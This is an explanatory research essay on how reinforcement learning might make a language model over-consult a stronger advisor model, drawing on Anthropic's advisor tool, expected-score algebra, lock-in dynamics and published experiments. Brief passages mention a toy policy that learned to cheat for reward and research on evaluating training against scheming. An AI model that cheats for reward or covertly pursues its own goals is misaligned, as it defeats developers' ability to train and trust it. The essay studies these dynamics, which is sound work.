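# Can reinforcement learning make a capable language model defer too much to a stronger one?

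## When does a model defer too much?

A language model defers to a more capable one when it passes on a question, or a decision inside a longer task, and relies on the reply. Developers build products this way because the most capable models are expensive to run and most steps of a long task do not need them. The arrangement depends on the smaller model consulting the stronger one at the right moments. If it never consults, it makes errors that the stronger model would have caught, but consulting every time raises costs and occasionally leads it to replace its own correct answer with a wrong one.

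Developers also train capable models with reinforcement learning, sometimes letting them consult a stronger model during training. This might teach a model to defer when it would have done better to use its own judgment. Researchers looking for this effect have to distinguish the model's confidence in its own answer, whether it consults the stronger model, and whether it follows the advice. For example, a model can consult on every question while assigning high probability to its own answers, or consult rarely but follow all the advice it receives.

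### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a feature that lets the cheaper model make this choice. The launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), pairs an "executor", Claude Sonnet or the smaller Claude Haiku, with an "advisor", the more expensive Claude Opus. The executor does all the work and calls the advisor when it reaches a decision it can't make well on its own. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the executor then carries on.

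The executor controls only when to call the advisor. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor sends no content with the call. Anthropic's server forwards the whole transcript so far, including every tool result and the text the executor has produced in the current turn. The advisor has no tools and typically returns 400 to 700 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), which Anthropic bills at the advisor's higher rate. Developers can cap the number of calls or prompt the executor to make more. Anthropic says that in the version built into Claude Code, a coding agent, the model decides when to call rather than following a fixed rule.

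The reported gains are uneven. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repair tasks in nine programming languages, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points above Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Calling the more expensive model can lower the total cost if an early plan saves Sonnet from repeated failed attempts. However, Sonnet alone ran with extended thinking, while the pair ran without it and with a special system prompt, so some of the saving may come from those settings. Haiku gained more on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, where adding the advisor raised its score from 19.7% to 41.2% but also increased the cost.

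Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026, with Sonnet 5 as executor and Claude Fable 5 as advisor. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's solo performance for 63% of the cost, with roughly one advisor call per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Krohn gives the absolute numbers in the podcast episode *Fable 5 as Advisor*. Sonnet 5 alone passed just over 75% of tasks at $0.75 each, the pair passed 84% at $1.40, and Fable alone passed 92% at more than $2. Adding the advisor to Sonnet nearly doubled the cost per task and raised the pass rate by about nine points, which is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than about seven dollars.

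Anthropic has measured errors in both directions. Executors tend to consult the stronger model too rarely on coding tasks, and a one-line reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points. Opus, as executor, usually consults at a suitable rate without prompting. When Anthropic required it to consult before its first change to any file, pass rates rose by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been consulting too little, but it also began to consult too often on tasks whose first step needs no planning. The net effect on a mixed workload was about zero. Whether a model consults too often or too rarely therefore depends on the kind of task as well as the rate.

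### Policy, reward and confidence

A model's policy is the rule, held in its weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Actions include writing a line of code and calling the advisor. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores outcomes with a number, called the reward, and makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program produces the reward by checking whether the answer is right, for instance by running tests on code. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an RL algorithm that samples several attempts at one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

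These definitions don't include the model's confidence. Reward depends on what the model does, so RL can in principle change how often a model consults a stronger one without changing its estimate of its own ability.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Researchers measure it from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, or by asking the model to state a number. The model's own success rate is the probability that it answers correctly without help. A model is well calibrated when the two agree, so that if it has 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about eighty are right. It is under-confident when its confidence is below its own success rate. A model's "belief" is shorthand for a probability estimate like its confidence.

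How often a model delegates to a stronger one can change without any change in its ability. In 18 experiments with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), *Nudgeability* (2026) found that switching between confident and doubtful wording changed the delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The problems on which behaviour changed were only weakly related to those the models could solve unaided. A high delegation rate is therefore poor evidence of low ability.

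### The expected-score rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The model answers a given question correctly with probability *p* when it works alone. The stronger model is right with probability *a*, and a consultation costs *c* points, which the model pays whether or not the reply is right. If the model simply adopts the reply, it earns *a* − *c* on average by consulting and *p* by answering alone. It should therefore consult only when

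*p* < *a* − *c*.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its baseline, with the penalty for help split into a fixed part and a part for waiting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule from expected losses. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong final answer and *γ* the penalty for a handover. The average loss is *γ* + (1 − *a*)*L* from handing over and (1 − *p*)*L* from answering alone, so handing over loses less exactly when *p* < *a* − *γ*/*L*. The ratio *γ*/*L* is the *c* used above, the penalty for help measured in units of one wrong answer. If *γ* is fixed, help is worth more when *L* is larger.

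The rule also covers handing a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies models that can pass a decision to a human whose preference is by definition the right answer. This makes *a* equal to 1, and the paper's threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the human's labour cost to the cost of an error.

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Alone, it is right on 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The stronger model is right on 90% of both, and each consultation lowers the reward by 0.15. The threshold for consulting is an accuracy of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the model should answer the easy questions itself and consult on the hard ones.

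| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.175 |
| Always consult | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Consult only on hard questions | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 |

Regret is the expected score lost relative to the best available decision. Always consulting has a regret of 0.10, all from the easy questions, where each call lowers the expected score by 0.20. These calls are over-reliance, which means consulting, or following advice, when the model's own judgment would score better in expectation.

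Always consulting still beats never consulting, by 0.075. A developer who tested only those two policies would conclude that heavy deference is worthwhile. The example also shows that a well-calibrated model can defer too much if it cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose it assigns 0.675, its average success rate, to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, since 67.5% of its answers are right. But 0.675 is below the 0.75 threshold, so applying the rule correctly makes it consult on every question.

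In long tasks the stronger model often gives advice rather than a finished answer, so *p* and *a* in the rule need different definitions. Here *p* is the chance of finishing the task well from this point without advice, and *a* is the chance with it. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Your Advisor* that uncertainty alone does not make consultation useful, since the executor may recover unaided, and that advice may help even when the executor appears confident. The value of *a* also depends on whether the executor acts on the advice. In their system, the executor received relevant advice and ignored it in 58% of the failures that remained on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks.

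A model can also defer too early in a task. In Shaikh's analysis, a model partway through a task can continue for a step to gather more evidence before deciding whether to hand over. Because that option has value, the best threshold for handing over is the same as or lower than the one found by comparing a handover with finishing alone. Anthropic's measurements fit this. On workloads where the executor would normally have made its first call at the seventh turn or later, a reminder to consult at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points in task performance. Anthropic's explanation is that an early call gives the advisor little context and can displace a better-timed one.

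### Three faults that produce the same behaviour

If the model's own success rate on a question is 0.80, and the stronger model and the penalty for consulting it are the same as before, the model should answer alone because its success rate is above the threshold of 0.75. Consulting would lower its expected reward by 0.05, but at least three faults would lead it to consult anyway.

A model may defer too much because its estimate of its own success rate is too low. A confidence of 0.70 is below the threshold, so deferring is the correct decision given that estimate.

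A model may know its own success rate and still defer too much because it applies the wrong threshold. For example, a model that ignores the price of consulting will consult when its success rate is 0.80 and the stronger model's is 0.90. Making it more confident in its own answers would not correct this error, because its confidence is already accurate.

The model may also overrate the stronger model. If it believes the stronger model is right 98% of the time, it computes a threshold of 0.83 and consults, even though it correctly estimates its own accuracy and the penalty for consulting.

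A record of calls cannot tell these apart. Let *m* be the amount by which confidence falls short of the true success rate, *e* the amount by which the model overrates its helper, and *t* the amount by which its threshold exceeds the one its own beliefs imply. The model consults when *p* − *m* < *a* + *e* − *c* + *t*, which is the same as

*p* < *a* − *c* + (*m* + *e* + *t*).

Only the sum in brackets affects behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of this for their setting, where a constant bias in confidence moves the effective threshold by the same amount. A model that underrates itself by ten points on every question acts exactly like a well-calibrated model whose threshold is ten points too high. The two models need different fixes, however, because better calibration removes only *m*. It could even make a model defer too much if over-confidence had been cancelling out an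 excessive threshold.

To separate the terms, an experimenter has to set some of them directly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model an explicit accuracy figure for the kind of case in front of it, such as 91%, and recorded the threshold accuracy at which the model switched from escalating to acting. They then removed the figure and used the new escalation rate to infer what accuracy the model was assuming. Across eight models, the threshold and the assumed accuracy were largely independent, and thresholds differed widely. The inference assumes that a model treats a supplied figure the same way as its own estimate, which is plausible but hard to check.

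Another way is to deduct more points for a consultation than a correct answer earns. Consulting then loses points whatever the values of *p* and *a*, so a model that still consults cannot be doing so merely because it underrates itself or overrates its helper. In the main experiment by You et al., all seven open-weight models still consulted when the deduction was this large.

Direct evidence on overrating comes mostly from research on people who delegate to AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who believes that an AI succeeds 70% of the time when it actually succeeds 65% of the time. Under the expected-score rule, this worker delegates too much, but only on tasks where the worker's own success rate is within five points above the correct threshold. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a simulation study, found that beliefs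 about the AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of delegation. Neither result shows that language models overrate one another.

An experiment can also make it hard for a model to overrate its helper by showing it the helper's record. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a game in which a model is shown its own score and a teammate's on earlier questions, then chooses which of them answers the next one. Grok 3 was still biased towards delegating. Its responses gave no compelling reason to delegate, and sometimes included the answer it would have given.

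### When heavy deference is no fault

If the stronger model is always available, at least as accurate on every question (*a* ≥ *p*) and free to call (*c* = 0), then consulting it 100% of the time has no regret. A high call rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model defers too much.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of when complete deference is rational. It considers a principal who can hand decisions to an agent with the same goals, and builds on a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. The principal does at least as well by handing over the decision, whatever the decision is, if and only if the principal has total trust in the agent. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every value of *t*, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least *t*, the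 principal also expects it to be at least *t*. Herrmann and colleagues think this demanding condition rarely holds in practice.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less than total trust. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives the chance of rain as either 60% or 40%. The principal, who would otherwise put it at 50%, thinks the forecaster is so under-confident that it will certainly rain when the forecast is 60% and certainly stay dry when it is 40%. The principal should let the forecaster decide any bet on rain, even though the forecaster will turn down some bets that the principal would want to take after hearing the forecast. By the same reasoning, a model could be right to consult a stronger model on every question of one type without accepting its judgment in general. However, the theorem doesn't include a fee for delegating, and with a fee, even total trust would not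 justify handing over every decision.

The plainest reason heavy deference becomes a fault is the penalty for consulting the stronger model. In the worked example, this penalty accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 lost on each easy question. The other 0.05 comes from the stronger model's errors and would remain if there were no penalty. Always consulting would then score 0.90, compared with 0.925 for consulting only on hard questions. This remaining loss occurs only if the stronger model is worse than the weaker one on some kinds of question. If it were right on 99% of the easy questions, consulting it every time would be worthwhile when there was no penalty.

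Sowietzki and colleagues tested constant consultation on real tasks, with a small Gemini model as executor, a larger one as advisor and a limit of four calls per task. On SWE-bench Verified, the executor solved 34.0% of tasks when it consulted at every opportunity and 48.0% when a separate controller that had learned when to consult made the decision. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the figures were 87.5% and 93.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, constant consultation scored 0.6 points higher than the controller but cost 12% more.

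The SWE-bench gap is weaker evidence against constant consultation than it first appears. When the researchers raised the limit on calls to ten, success under constant consultation rose by 20.7 points, which put it above the controller, though at a higher cost. The model had probably been using its few calls at the wrong moments, which is a different problem from getting too much advice. τ²-bench is a clearer case of too much advice, because success there fell when the limit went up.

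The remaining condition is that the advisor can become unavailable. Anthropic's documentation lists error codes for an advisor that is overloaded, over its rate limit, too slow or otherwise unavailable, and in each case the executor continues without advice. A model can also be suspended entirely. *Which Claude model should you use?* (nicolleweeks, 2026) reported in mid-June that Claude Fable 5 was under suspension after three days in service, though by July Anthropic was recommending it as an advisor.

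An outage of the stronger model does little lasting harm to a model that can still do the work. The model in the example would fall from 0.75 to the 0.675 it scores alone. But if its success rate on easy questions had slipped from 0.95 to 0.80 after long reliance on help, it would fall to 0.60. A policy of always consulting scores 0.75 in both cases while the stronger model is available, so tests run under that condition would not detect the decline.

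## How could reward training teach a model to stop using its own judgment?

Reward training could teach a model to stop using its own judgment in four ways, none of which requires the model to become less confident. Three follow from algebra alone: the reward may include no penalty for asking for help, a model that often asks may get too little practice answering on its own, and training may penalize errors more heavily than actual use does. The fourth, uneven updates to the token that encodes the choice, comes from an experiment on a related decision, in which a model chooses between short and long reasoning.

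### Help without a price

If the training reward counts only right answers, *c* is zero and RL reinforces consulting whenever *p* is below *a*. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and each call costs the developer the equivalent of 0.15 points in use, as in the earlier examples, the model will consult when it should answer by itself on every question where its own success rate is between 0.75 and 0.90. The learning has worked correctly, because this policy is the best one for the reward the developer wrote.

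When the helper's advantage is smaller than the cost of calling it, each call loses *c* − (*a* − *p*), where *c* is the cost of the call, *a* is the helper's success rate and *p* is the model's own. This loss is largest when the model is almost as good as its helper. If the model's success rate is 0.89 and the helper's is 0.90, a call raises the chance of success by 0.01 and costs 0.15. A reward that ignores the cost of calls therefore does the most harm to capable models. But RL learns slowly from small differences in reward, so a short training run might never teach the model to make the most wasteful calls.

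Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, put a price on a comparable choice. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with a token that selects either a short answer or a long chain of reasoning. A correct short answer earned 1, a correct long one earned 1 − *γ*, and any wrong answer earned −1. If the two modes are right with probabilities *p*ₛ and *p*ₗ, their average rewards are 2*p*ₛ − 1 and (2 − *γ*)*p*ₗ − 1, so the short answer pays more when

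*p*ₛ > *p*ₗ − *γp*ₗ/2.

This is the expected-score rule with a penalty of *γp*ₗ/2. Because the reward deducts *γ* only from correct answers, the penalty is smaller on questions where long reasoning usually fails. With *γ* at 0.5, it would be 0.225 points when the long mode is right 90% of the time and 0.07 when it is right 28% of the time. If a developer copied this design for calls to a stronger model, the penalty would be smallest on the questions where calls help least often. Deducting the same amount whether or not the reply is right avoids this problem.

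### Lock-in

Pricing help correctly does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy also determines which attempts the model gets to learn from. Let *q* be the probability of consulting. The model computes it from a logit *z*, a number that can take any value, by the formula *q* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The average reward is *q*(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, and its gradient with respect to *z* is

*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *c* − *p*).

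RL raises *z* when this is positive and lowers it when it is negative. With only these two actions, the sign is always right for the model's current ability, but the size of the update also depends on how often the model already consults. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when the model consults half the time and about 0.02 when it consults 98% of the time, so a strong habit changes roughly thirteen times more slowly than an even split.

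The model gets better at solving problems mainly by trying to solve them. When it defers to the stronger model instead, its response contains no attempt that reward training could improve. Lock-in occurs when a policy tries an action so rarely that training can no longer reveal the action's value.

Suppose the model answers 40% of some kind of question correctly on its own, and could reach 90% with enough practice. Consulting the stronger model gives an average reward of 0.75 after the penalty for calling it. That is initially 0.35 more than the model gets by answering alone, so the call rate rises from the first update and the model gets less practice. If the call rate gets close to 100% before the model's own success rate passes 75%, the average reward settles at about 0.75, when the model could have reached 0.90 by learning to answer alone.

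Sampling makes the problem worse. A GRPO group often contains eight attempts. If the model consults with probability 0.98, all eight attempts will be consultations about 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and only about 15% of groups will include an attempt to answer alone. The all-consultation groups may teach the model to write better requests, but they provide no comparison between consulting and answering alone. If all eight replies are right and receive the same penalty for consulting, their rewards are identical and the group produces no update.

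The expected-score rule does not detect this failure because it does not count the skill that the model never acquired. While the model's own success rate is 0.40, consulting, with an expected score of 0.75, is the correct decision and has no regret.

The model becomes over-reliant in the strict sense if it then gains the skill elsewhere, for instance in later training on similar questions without a helper. Its own success rate is now 0.90, but it may still consult the stronger model on 98% of questions when that model is available, losing 0.15 in reward on each call. Further training with the helper would lower the call rate, but the average gradient would be only about 0.003 in size, compared with 0.0375 if the model consulted half the time. This seems the most plausible way for lock-in to produce a capable model that defers too much.

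*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates, so even a good reward function cannot reinforce behaviour that the model does not try.

### The effect of the starting point

The two-action calculation leaves out something that real models have, which is several ways of working alone. The research group Geodesic studied a toy policy with three actions. The update to each action's logit is its probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward:

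*π*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Training can reinforce a common action faster than a better but rarer one. Suppose a model makes a hasty attempt 65% of the time, for an average reward of 0.20. It consults a stronger model 30% of the time, for 0.75, and works the problem out carefully 5% of the time, for 0.90. The overall average reward is 0.40. The update to each action is its frequency times the amount its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 for consulting and 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 for careful work. Consulting grows about four times as fast despite its lower reward because it is six times as common.

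In the toy model, this does not last. As the model consults more often, the average reward approaches 0.75 and the advantage of consulting approaches zero, while careful work keeps an advantage of about 0.15. Geodesic reports that with fixed rewards, a policy that follows the exact gradient always reaches the best action eventually. In one of its examples, honest work earned 0.8 and cheating earned 1. When cheating was initially rare, the policy learned honest work first and turned to cheating only with further training. By the same reasoning, a model could first learn to consult and later learn to work carefully. If training stopped in between, the model would still depend on the stronger one.

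If two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less, whichever of the first two starts out more likely keeps gaining probability relative to the other. When Geodesic started those two at equal probability and drew a finite number of samples, the first few samples led different runs to favor different actions. Runs differed more with small batches and high learning rates. GRPO also learns from finite samples, and Geodesic expects it to behave similarly. If consulting the stronger model and working alone earn about the same reward, two runs with the same reward function could then end up consulting it at quite different rates.

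*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for RLVR in language models: apart from sampling noise, a response's probability changes in proportion to its current value. The equation resembles replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model how a type's share of a population grows with its fitness. The starting point also affects the outcome of actual training runs. In *PRIOR* (2026), three versions of a model went through the same RL recipe and reached similar accuracy, but finished with tool-use rates of about 75%, 21% and 5%.

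Training on diverse tasks may also favour consulting a stronger model. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL selects for explicit reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. In the toy model, a reasoning pattern that starts out unlikely can still dominate if training is diverse enough. The same could be true of consulting. Asking a stronger model works on nearly any task, so every environment could reinforce the habit, whereas skill at debugging or algebra has to develop in its own domain. The argument holds only if an update made in one environment carries over to the others.

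A model's starting point can also determine why it consults the stronger one, because RL rewards a call the same way whatever the reason for it. Geodesic simulates two internal patterns that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves but generalised differently. Changing the fee for a call could expose such a difference between deferring models. If the fee doubled, a model whose calls depended on the fee and its own chance of success would call less often, while one that had only learned to call on long questions would call as often as before.

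### Penalties that are harsher in training than in use

A developer who worries about confident errors may reward a right answer with 1 point, deduct *L* points for a wrong one and give 0 for consulting. Answering alone then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is sensible if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and good are equal in use, *L* is 1 and the correct threshold is 50%. A model that keeps the 75% threshold will then defer on every question where its success rate is between 50% and 75%. At 70%, it gives up an average gain of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a quarter of all questions fall in this range, and the average loss on them is 0.25.

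Much of this loss comes from paying a flat 0 for consulting, which ignores whether the stronger model's reply is right. Suppose instead that the developer scores the final answer in the same way whoever supplies it, and deducts a fee of *f* points for each call. A wrong answer then scores 1 + *L* points less than a right one, so by Shaikh's version of the expected-score rule the model should consult when

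*p* < *a* − *f*/(1 + *L*).

With *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, the threshold is 0.825 when the penalty *L* is 3 and 0.75 when it is 1. If a model keeps the higher threshold after *L* drops from 3 to 1, it defers too much only when its success rate is between 0.75 and 0.825. At a success rate of 0.80, it loses 0.10 per call.

Both calculations assume that the model keeps its training threshold when deployed. It might change the threshold if the prompt states the new penalties and the model has learned to respond to such statements. Even a large penalty may not make a model cautious if the harm it penalizes is rare. In *TAP* (2026), acting without checking caused harm only in a risky version of the task that made up about 10% of episodes, and training with GRPO on the average reward made agents check less often before acting.

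### Updates to the token that makes the choice

The training algorithm can distort the choice between modes even when the reward is sound. Fang and colleagues first trained their model on a long and a short response to every question, so that both modes would start about equally likely. They then applied ordinary GRPO, sampling eight responses to each of 128 questions at every update. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses had fallen below ten, and the model was choosing the short mode for easy and hard questions alike.

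They attribute this to GRPO averaging the update over all the tokens in a response. The token that selects the mode comes first, and if *T* tokens follow it, its share of the update is 1/(*T* + 1). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the original reasoning model averaged 5,675 tokens per response, while the model that supplied the short examples averaged 721. At those lengths, the token for long reasoning would receive updates about one eighth as large as the token for short answers would.

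How would this carry over to consulting? Let *w*₍c₎ be the weight on the first token of a response that hands the question over, and *w*₍s₎ the weight on the first token of a solo attempt. If GRPO measures advantages from the true average reward, and length does not depend on whether the answer is right, the average update to the logit for consulting on one question is

*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *c* − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*w*₍c₎ + *qw*₍s₎].

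The bracket is always positive, so unequal lengths cannot by themselves move the policy towards the worse action on that question, but they do change how fast it moves. If a handover takes 50 further tokens and a solo solution takes 2,000, the weights are 1/51 and 1/2001. For the same difference in reward, a policy that consults on 2% of attempts adjusts about 22 times faster than one that consults on 98%. The model would quickly learn to hand questions over and slowly unlearn it, which makes lock-in harder to escape.

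A collapse to one mode across all questions, like the one in *Thinkless*, needs a further cause. One possible cause is that hard questions produce the longest responses, so they have the least influence on the mode token, even though long reasoning helps most on them.

The result also depends on how a product arranges its calls. In Anthropic's advisor tool, the executor keeps working after the advice arrives, so tasks with and without a call may both run to thousands of tokens. The difference in weights then largely disappears, though the decision to call still receives only a small part of each update. For these reasons, *Thinkless* is better evidence that a mode can vanish early in RL than that models will learn to consult too much.

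Fang and colleagues fixed the collapse by giving the mode token its own weight, independent of response length. They set that weight to 1/1000 and still divided the update to the answer tokens by the number of those tokens. The resulting model used long reasoning on 13% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and on 26% of those from Minerva Algebra. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, it used long reasoning on every problem.

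### The pull of growing skill

The main pressure against over-consulting is that a model's solo attempts earn more reward as it improves. The corrected version of *Thinkless* shows this in the choice between short and long answers. Long answers became more common at first because they were more often right. As training improved the short answers and the model learned to reserve them for simpler questions, their reward rose and their share recovered. Long answers became less accurate in the second half of training, which Fang and colleagues attribute to their being used for a harder mix of questions.

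If the policy shifts quickly while skill grows slowly, the model abandons solo attempts before they become worthwhile, and the recovery comes too late. Fang and colleagues warn of this when the weight on the mode token is too large. The policy then sorts questions by the model's initial accuracy, sending them to the long mode before the short mode can learn to answer them.

In the earlier example, the model's solo skill *p* starts at 0.40 and could reach 0.90, while consulting earns 0.75. Suppose the logit of its probability of consulting, *q*, changes at the rate *ηq*(1 − *q*)(0.75 − *p*), and its skill changes at the rate *k*(1 − *q*)(0.90 − *p*), where *η* sets how fast the decision to consult adapts and *k* how fast practice improves skill. The second rate includes the factor 1 − *q* because only solo attempts count as practice. If the model starts by consulting half the time, the ratio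 *η*/*k* determines how high *q* climbs before skill reaches 0.75 and reward starts to favor solo attempts.

| *η*/*k* | Highest call rate | Time for skill to reach 0.75, compared with practising on every question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 3 times as long |
| 30 | 98.4% | 28 times as long |
| 50 | 99.94% | about 600 times as long |

In this idealised model the call rate never reaches 100%, so skill always reaches 0.75 eventually and the policy stops consulting. With a ratio of 10, the period of heavy consulting is short. With a ratio of 50, any realistic training run would end while the policy was still consulting on nearly every question, and the result would look like permanent lock-in. When the call rate peaked, fewer than one GRPO group in two hundred would contain a solo attempt.

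The equations are too simple to predict a real call rate. They treat all questions as one kind and assume, for convenience and without measurements, that skill grows in proportion to the remaining gap. In real training, skill also transfers between questions and from tasks where no helper is available, and both kinds of transfer would weaken lock-in. The equations are still useful for showing that a modest change in the relative speeds can determine whether heavy consulting is brief or outlasts training. Warm-up examples that mix solo work with consulting might help by lowering the call rate at the start of reward training.

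A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests a related reason for RL to favour independent work. Training may select for a behaviour whose rewards improve quickly with practice, even if the behaviour is ineffective at first. A model can learn to improve its requests and its use of advice, but the helper's accuracy limits what it can gain by handing over a task. Working alone doesn't have this limit, provided the model practises enough to improve.

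### Measuring the pressures separately

Several of these pressures may act in the same training run, and a rising call rate does not show which is responsible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a framework for problems of this kind, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, on 3 December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with measurements, so that developers can act on the cause. Apollo Research and its co-authors tested TSD on more than one model and RL pipeline. They also discuss evaluating training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own.

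Consulting a stronger model when the solo success rate is above the correct threshold could be one such trait. For a policy with only two actions, elementary probability gives a simple decomposition. Write 1 for an attempt that consults and 0 for one that does not. If the reward includes a penalty *L* for errors and a fee *f* for calls, the covariance between consulting and reward on one question is

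*q*(1 − *q*)[(*a* − *p*) + *L*(*a* − *p*) − *f*].

The three terms in the square brackets come from additional right answers, avoided penalties and the fee. For a model that consults half the time, with *p* = 0.80, *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, their contributions are 0.025, 0.075 and −0.075 when the penalty *L* is 3. The sum is 0.025, so the call rate rises. When *L* is 1, the contribution from avoided penalties drops to 0.025 and the sum becomes −0.025, so the call rate falls.

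A researcher could estimate these contributions from training logs that record, for each attempt, whether the model consulted, whether the final answer was right and how much reward was deducted for consulting. If the deduction contributes nothing, the problem is that the model can consult without losing reward. If most of the upward pressure comes from avoiding penalties for errors, the researcher should check whether errors do enough harm in use to justify those penalties. Lock-in would be harder to see, because every contribution shrinks as *q* approaches 1. To detect it, the researcher would have to make the model answer some questions alone and compare its score with the reward it gets when it consults. To test for uneven token updates, the researcher could repeat the run with a separate weight on the decision to consult and see whether the model consults at a different rate.

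Still, covariance with reward does not always predict what RL will do in a large network. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Among responses to the same question, longer ones were slightly less likely to be right, yet the average length rose from 585 tokens to about 960 in ten training steps and passed 2,000 by step 40. With a different prompt and a limit of 32 tokens, longer responses again did slightly worse, but training made responses shorter on average.

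Lin and colleagues' explanation is that some small changes to a network's weights affect its output far more than others. They split the possible changes into directions, where *z*ₖ measures how direction *k* affects length, *r*ₖ how it affects reward and *μ*ₖ how sensitive the output is to it. The covariance between length and reward sums the products *z*ₖ*r*ₖ, plus a remainder that the policy gradient cannot affect. The initial change in length under the gradient sums *μ*ₖ*z*ₖ*r*ₖ, so a few very sensitive directions can outweigh the rest and give it the opposite sign from the covariance. When Lin and colleagues damped those directions, the predicted growth in length fell by 85% to 87%, while 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy remained.

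The prediction of initial length changes was right in all three settings Lin and colleagues examined, though it describes an idealised gradient. In the main setting, the first real update slightly reduced length, and the growth came from small, consistent updates that accumulated over later steps. If a tendency to consult the stronger model also lies along a sensitive direction, early RL could strengthen it even on questions where consulting scores worse than answering alone. The study measured length, so whether consulting behaves this way is an open question.

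## Has excessive deference appeared in training runs?

In at least one published experiment, training made models defer too much to a stronger one. The models were small, their helper was far better than they were, and the damage appeared only when the experimenters limited the help. No published experiment appears to show the same effect in a model that was already strong at its task. For capable models, the evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

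To show excessive deference directly, a study would have to train a model with RL while a stronger model is available, then find that the trained model consults the stronger one on questions it could have answered itself and scores lower as a result. Many studies of consulting cannot show this because they never train the model that consults. Sowietzki and colleagues, for instance, trained only a separate controller and left both language models unchanged.

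### Two small models that learned always to ask

*Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing excessive deference in training. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on mathematics problems. Each model could work on a problem and then either give its own answer or ask DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, whose answer then counted as the final one. The small model received 1 point for a correct answer of its own. The researchers varied how much it received when DeepSeek-R1 supplied the correct answer.

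When they also set that amount to 1, both models began asking for help on every problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.4% of the test problems, so on nearly all of them asking earned at least as much reward as trying. This is the effect of offering help without a penalty when the helper is unusually strong.

In testing, the researchers let the small models call DeepSeek-R1 on at most 30% of problems and sent any further requests back to the small model. Accuracy was about 30%. DeepSeek-R1 alone would have supplied nearly all of that, so the small models must have solved almost none of the other 70% of problems. After ordinary RL without a helper, Qwen solved 56.1% of the problems by itself and Llama 51.2%. Passing a random 30% of problems to DeepSeek-R1 raised those figures to 67.2% and 65.1%. With the same amount of help in testing, then, each model scored at least 35 points lower after training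 with free access to the helper than after training without it.

Fang, Han and colleagues conclude that the models lost their ability to reason. Their test cannot establish this, because a model that could still reason but kept asking for help would get the same score. Blocking requests for help and forcing the model to answer would distinguish the two cases. The experiment does show that the models lost their willingness to answer. It did not measure confidence, and the reward is enough to explain the behaviour even if confidence did not change.

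The fault came from a mismatch between training, where help was free and unlimited, and use, where it was scarce. With unlimited free help, always asking would have scored 98.4% and had no regret. A developer could create the same mismatch with a more capable model, but the incentive to ask would be weaker because it is proportional to *a* − *p*, the helper's accuracy minus the model's own. With this helper, that difference is 0.58 for a model that solves 40% of problems alone and 0.08 for one that solves 90%.

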